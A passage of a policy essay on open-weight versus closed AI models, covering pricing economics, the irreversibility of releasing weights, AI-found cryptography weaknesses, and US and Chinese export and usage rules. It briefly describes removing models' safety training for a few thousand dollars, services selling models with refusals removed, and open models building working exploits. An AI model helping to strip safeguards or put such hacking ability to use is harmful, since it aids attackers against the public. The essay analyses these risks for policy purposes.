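Once an open model crosses a threshold, any company with enough chips can sell it, and competition should push the price towards the cost of running it. Closed developers can then charge extra only for what their models still do better. Uren considers hidden flaws in Chinese models a smaller risk than American companies being unable to compete with models that are good enough and far cheaper.

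The earlier formula for delegating work to an agent shows how much extra a better model is worth:

extra value per task = (closed success rate − open success rate) × (human time + cost of failure)

With invented success rates and a person's time at $60 an hour, the results vary enormously:

| Task | Open model succeeds | Closed model succeeds | Human time plus cost of failure | Worth paying extra |
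|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a customer's message | 98% | 99% | 1 minute | 1 cent |
| An hour of coding | 60% | 70% | 80 minutes | $8 |
| An hour of coding where failures are expensive | 60% | 70% | 150 minutes | $15 |
| An hour of coding, after both models improve | 97% | 99% | 80 minutes | $1.60 |

The last row supports the case for erosion. The closed model is still better, but the premium it can command has fallen from $8 to $1.60.

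Lambert (2026) replied to this argument on 1 June in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*. He thinks people who depend on coding agents will always pay for the best one, and says he would pay $2,000 a month for the tools he already had. His buyers move out of the table's last row, because each better model lets them attempt harder work, on which the open model fails more often. If extra intelligence stopped being useful, he expects closed developers would compete on speed. They can also design the model, harness and servers to work together, whereas an open model has to work on many different systems.

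He concedes part of the case for erosion. He expects the closed developers' business of selling tokens to other companies to decay, and predicts that they will offer their best models there later, partly to make distillation harder. The two views can be tested against each other:

| What to watch | If open equivalents erode margins | If Lambert is right |
|---|---|---|
| Price people pay for the best coding agent | Falls soon after an open model comes close | Stays high |
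| Where closed developers sell their best model | By the token as well, to keep customers from leaving | First in their own products |
| Shape of the market in 5 to 10 years | Many hosts selling similar models cheaply | A few very large companies, as in cloud computing |

Prices in 2026 are poor evidence for either side. The chip shortage keeps open models more expensive than they need to be, and investors' money keeps closed subscriptions cheap. A programmer who pays $200 for $2,460 worth of Fable shows only that they value it at $200. Lambert himself thinks subsidies and the race to build data centres will be the main influences on prices in the near term, and that many companies are forcing agents on employees who get little from them.

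Each view may be right for different work. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Ars Technica that companies decide whether to pay for closed models one workload at a time. Closed developers would then lose message sorting but keep difficult coding, and their profits would depend on how much difficult work there is.

### What nobody can take back

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor, restrict or withdraw the model. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will still refuse them after publication, but users can often undo that training. The House report puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

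Hosts are already a weak check on misuse of the best open models. These models are large enough that attackers may need a host to run them, and a host could watch for attacks and refuse service. But the notes to Lambert's October podcast link to two services, Abliteration.ai and Morph, that sell access to open models with the refusals removed.

Developers can also leave a dangerous skill out of a model before publishing it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

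Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5 suggests that a developer can separate attack from defence to some extent. DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* that Anthropic left out offensive training, and that the model matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but trails it at exploiting them. With an open model, though, others can try to train the missing skill back in. A tester could measure how well leaving out the training protects an open model by recording how much computing it takes to restore the skill.

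Because release is permanent, a delay can be worthwhile even when disaster is unlikely. It pays when

chance of serious harm × size of harm × share that the delay prevents > monthly benefit × months of delay

Suppose an open model has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, delaying its release by two months would let defenders prevent half of that damage, and the public loses $50 million of benefits for each month of delay. The delay then prevents an expected $250 million of damage and costs $100 million. But if an equally capable open model is already out, attackers will use that one, so the delay prevents almost nothing and still costs $100 million. Holding back weights therefore matters most for the first open model to cross a threshold.

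AISI calls the lag between closed and open models *preparation time*, because defenders can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an open one. On 27 August, around the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

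### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Cryptography keeps messages and payments private and proves that a software update is genuine. Some of the methods in use today would fail against a large quantum computer, so the United States has adopted *post-quantum* standards that rely on different mathematics. In the week of 30 November, AI companies disclosed two sets of discoveries, which Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, keep carefully apart:

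| Discovery | What it affects | Practical danger |
|---|---|---|
| A theoretical attack that Anthropic published on 30 November | The post-quantum standards, which use mathematical structures called lattices | None at present, though Anthropic is less confident in the standards for the long run |
| Weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately and confirmed on 5 December | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet now | No immediate threat to the public, according to both companies |

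Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding the methods. They also now plan to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to finish the most critical systems sooner.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects America's classified and military networks, had told the operators of those networks to speed up the same change. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), operators should list everywhere they use the vulnerable cryptography, update their web connections and decide what to do about equipment that can't be updated. From 1 January, new purchases for these networks must use quantum-resistant methods. The agency also stresses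 making cryptography easy to replace, which is sensible when Anthropic has just weakened confidence in the new methods.

As a rough estimate, if open models reach this ability four to seven months after 5 December, the lag that AISI measured in hacking, an open model could find the same weaknesses between April and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI might finish in time. The deadlines for US government agencies would be years too late. Agencies have until 2030 and 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to finish, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

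The real date could easily be later. The two companies used unreleased models, so the closed models available to the public may not have the ability yet. Lambert also finds open models furthest behind in science. The date could also be earlier, because the companies made the discoveries some time before announcing them and won't say when. Anyone who now knows that weaknesses exist has more reason to look for them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also raises the possibility that somebody steals the methods from the companies.

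Preparation cannot prevent all of the damage. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. Changing the cryptography in 2027 will protect messages sent afterwards, but not a medical record that a spy copied in 2025.

The preparation time also helps some defenders more than others. Defenders without access to the closed model can start preparing only when an open model arrives, which is when the preparation time ends. *Chinese cybersecurity expert*, an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports a similar concern from Chen Libo, a security engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who spoke at an event held by the open developer MiniMax. If only a few foreign models can find serious flaws, he warned, other countries can't choose when to defend themselves. The source has an obvious interest, but the point applies equally to a hospital in Brazil.

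### The dispute over open releases

In July 2026 Microsoft published an open letter in favour of open models, signed by 80 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The signatories argued that open models let factories and hospitals run specialised systems locally without paying frontier prices, and that closed models create concentrated points of failure. They also argued that openness improves security because many people can look for flaws. They asked the government to give start-ups more access to computing and not to treat all distillation as theft.

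The security argument comes from open-source software and applies only partly to AI models. Outsiders can test a downloaded model more thoroughly than one behind a paid interface, and AISI agrees that some safety research needs the weights. But while users of a flawed program can install a corrected version, an attacker who has a model without safeguards has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Many of the signatories also benefit commercially from open models, including Nvidia, which sells chips.

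Lambert is more concerned with who controls AI. He thinks restrictions would leave fewer companies in control, reduce safety research and slow innovation, and that these effects would be far harder to undo than the restrictions were to impose. Both sides therefore argue that the other's policy would be hard to reverse. Some of the lost research might never happen, but a government can at least repeal a law, whereas it can't recall released weights. That difference favours short delays with a fixed end over permanent bans.

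Some developers of open models also support limits. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would be strong enough to make real harm possible. Papadatos, who criticised Hugging Face's chief, also favours limits. The House report cites breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If so, an open model less capable than Mythos has already helped cause serious harm.

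Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the two House committees, are mainly worried about dependence on China. They want the federal government to stop using Chinese models and to remove them from sensitive work in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want strong American open models. Uren likes that idea but finds the report vague about the specific security risks. DoorDash, one of the companies the committees questioned, already treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

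China's government has proposed the most specific limits on capability. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft limits cover models trained on data that China classes as important, if they have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. The commerce ministry says the limits are meant to keep criminals and other hostile groups from attacking infrastructure. Webster (2026) had warned in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, against reading Xi Jinping's praise of openness as a final decision, because Xi paired it with a call for control.

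| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it keep a dangerous open model from attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| US order excluding DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies | In force | No |
| Wider US ban in federal systems and sensitive infrastructure | Recommendation of the House report | No |
| Making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Under discussion in November | No |
| Chinese registration of AI technology exports | In force since 16 October | Not so far |
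| Chinese licences for exporting the largest or highest-ranked models | Draft, with comments due by 15 November | Possibly |

The American measures may reduce dependence on China because they affect which models law-abiding organisations use, but an attacker will ignore them. The disclosure plan is explicitly meant to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

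The Chinese measures apply before the weights leave the country, which is the only time a limit can work. It is unclear how strict they will be. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases within a week, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), and the draft promises simpler procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licences. The draft also exempts paid online access, so a Chinese developer could keep its best models closed and sell access to them abroad.

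A model's size is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Kimi K3 is above the two-trillion limit but solved nothing in Anthropic's exploit test, while GLM-5.3-Flash, which runs on hardware costing at most $15,000, built a working attack on Chrome. A better rule would require developers to test hacking ability directly and withhold the weights until most users have received fixes for the flaws the model finds, with a latest release date set in advance. Governments would still need to agree on the test, because one developer publishing weights in a country outside the agreement would end the preparation time for everyone.
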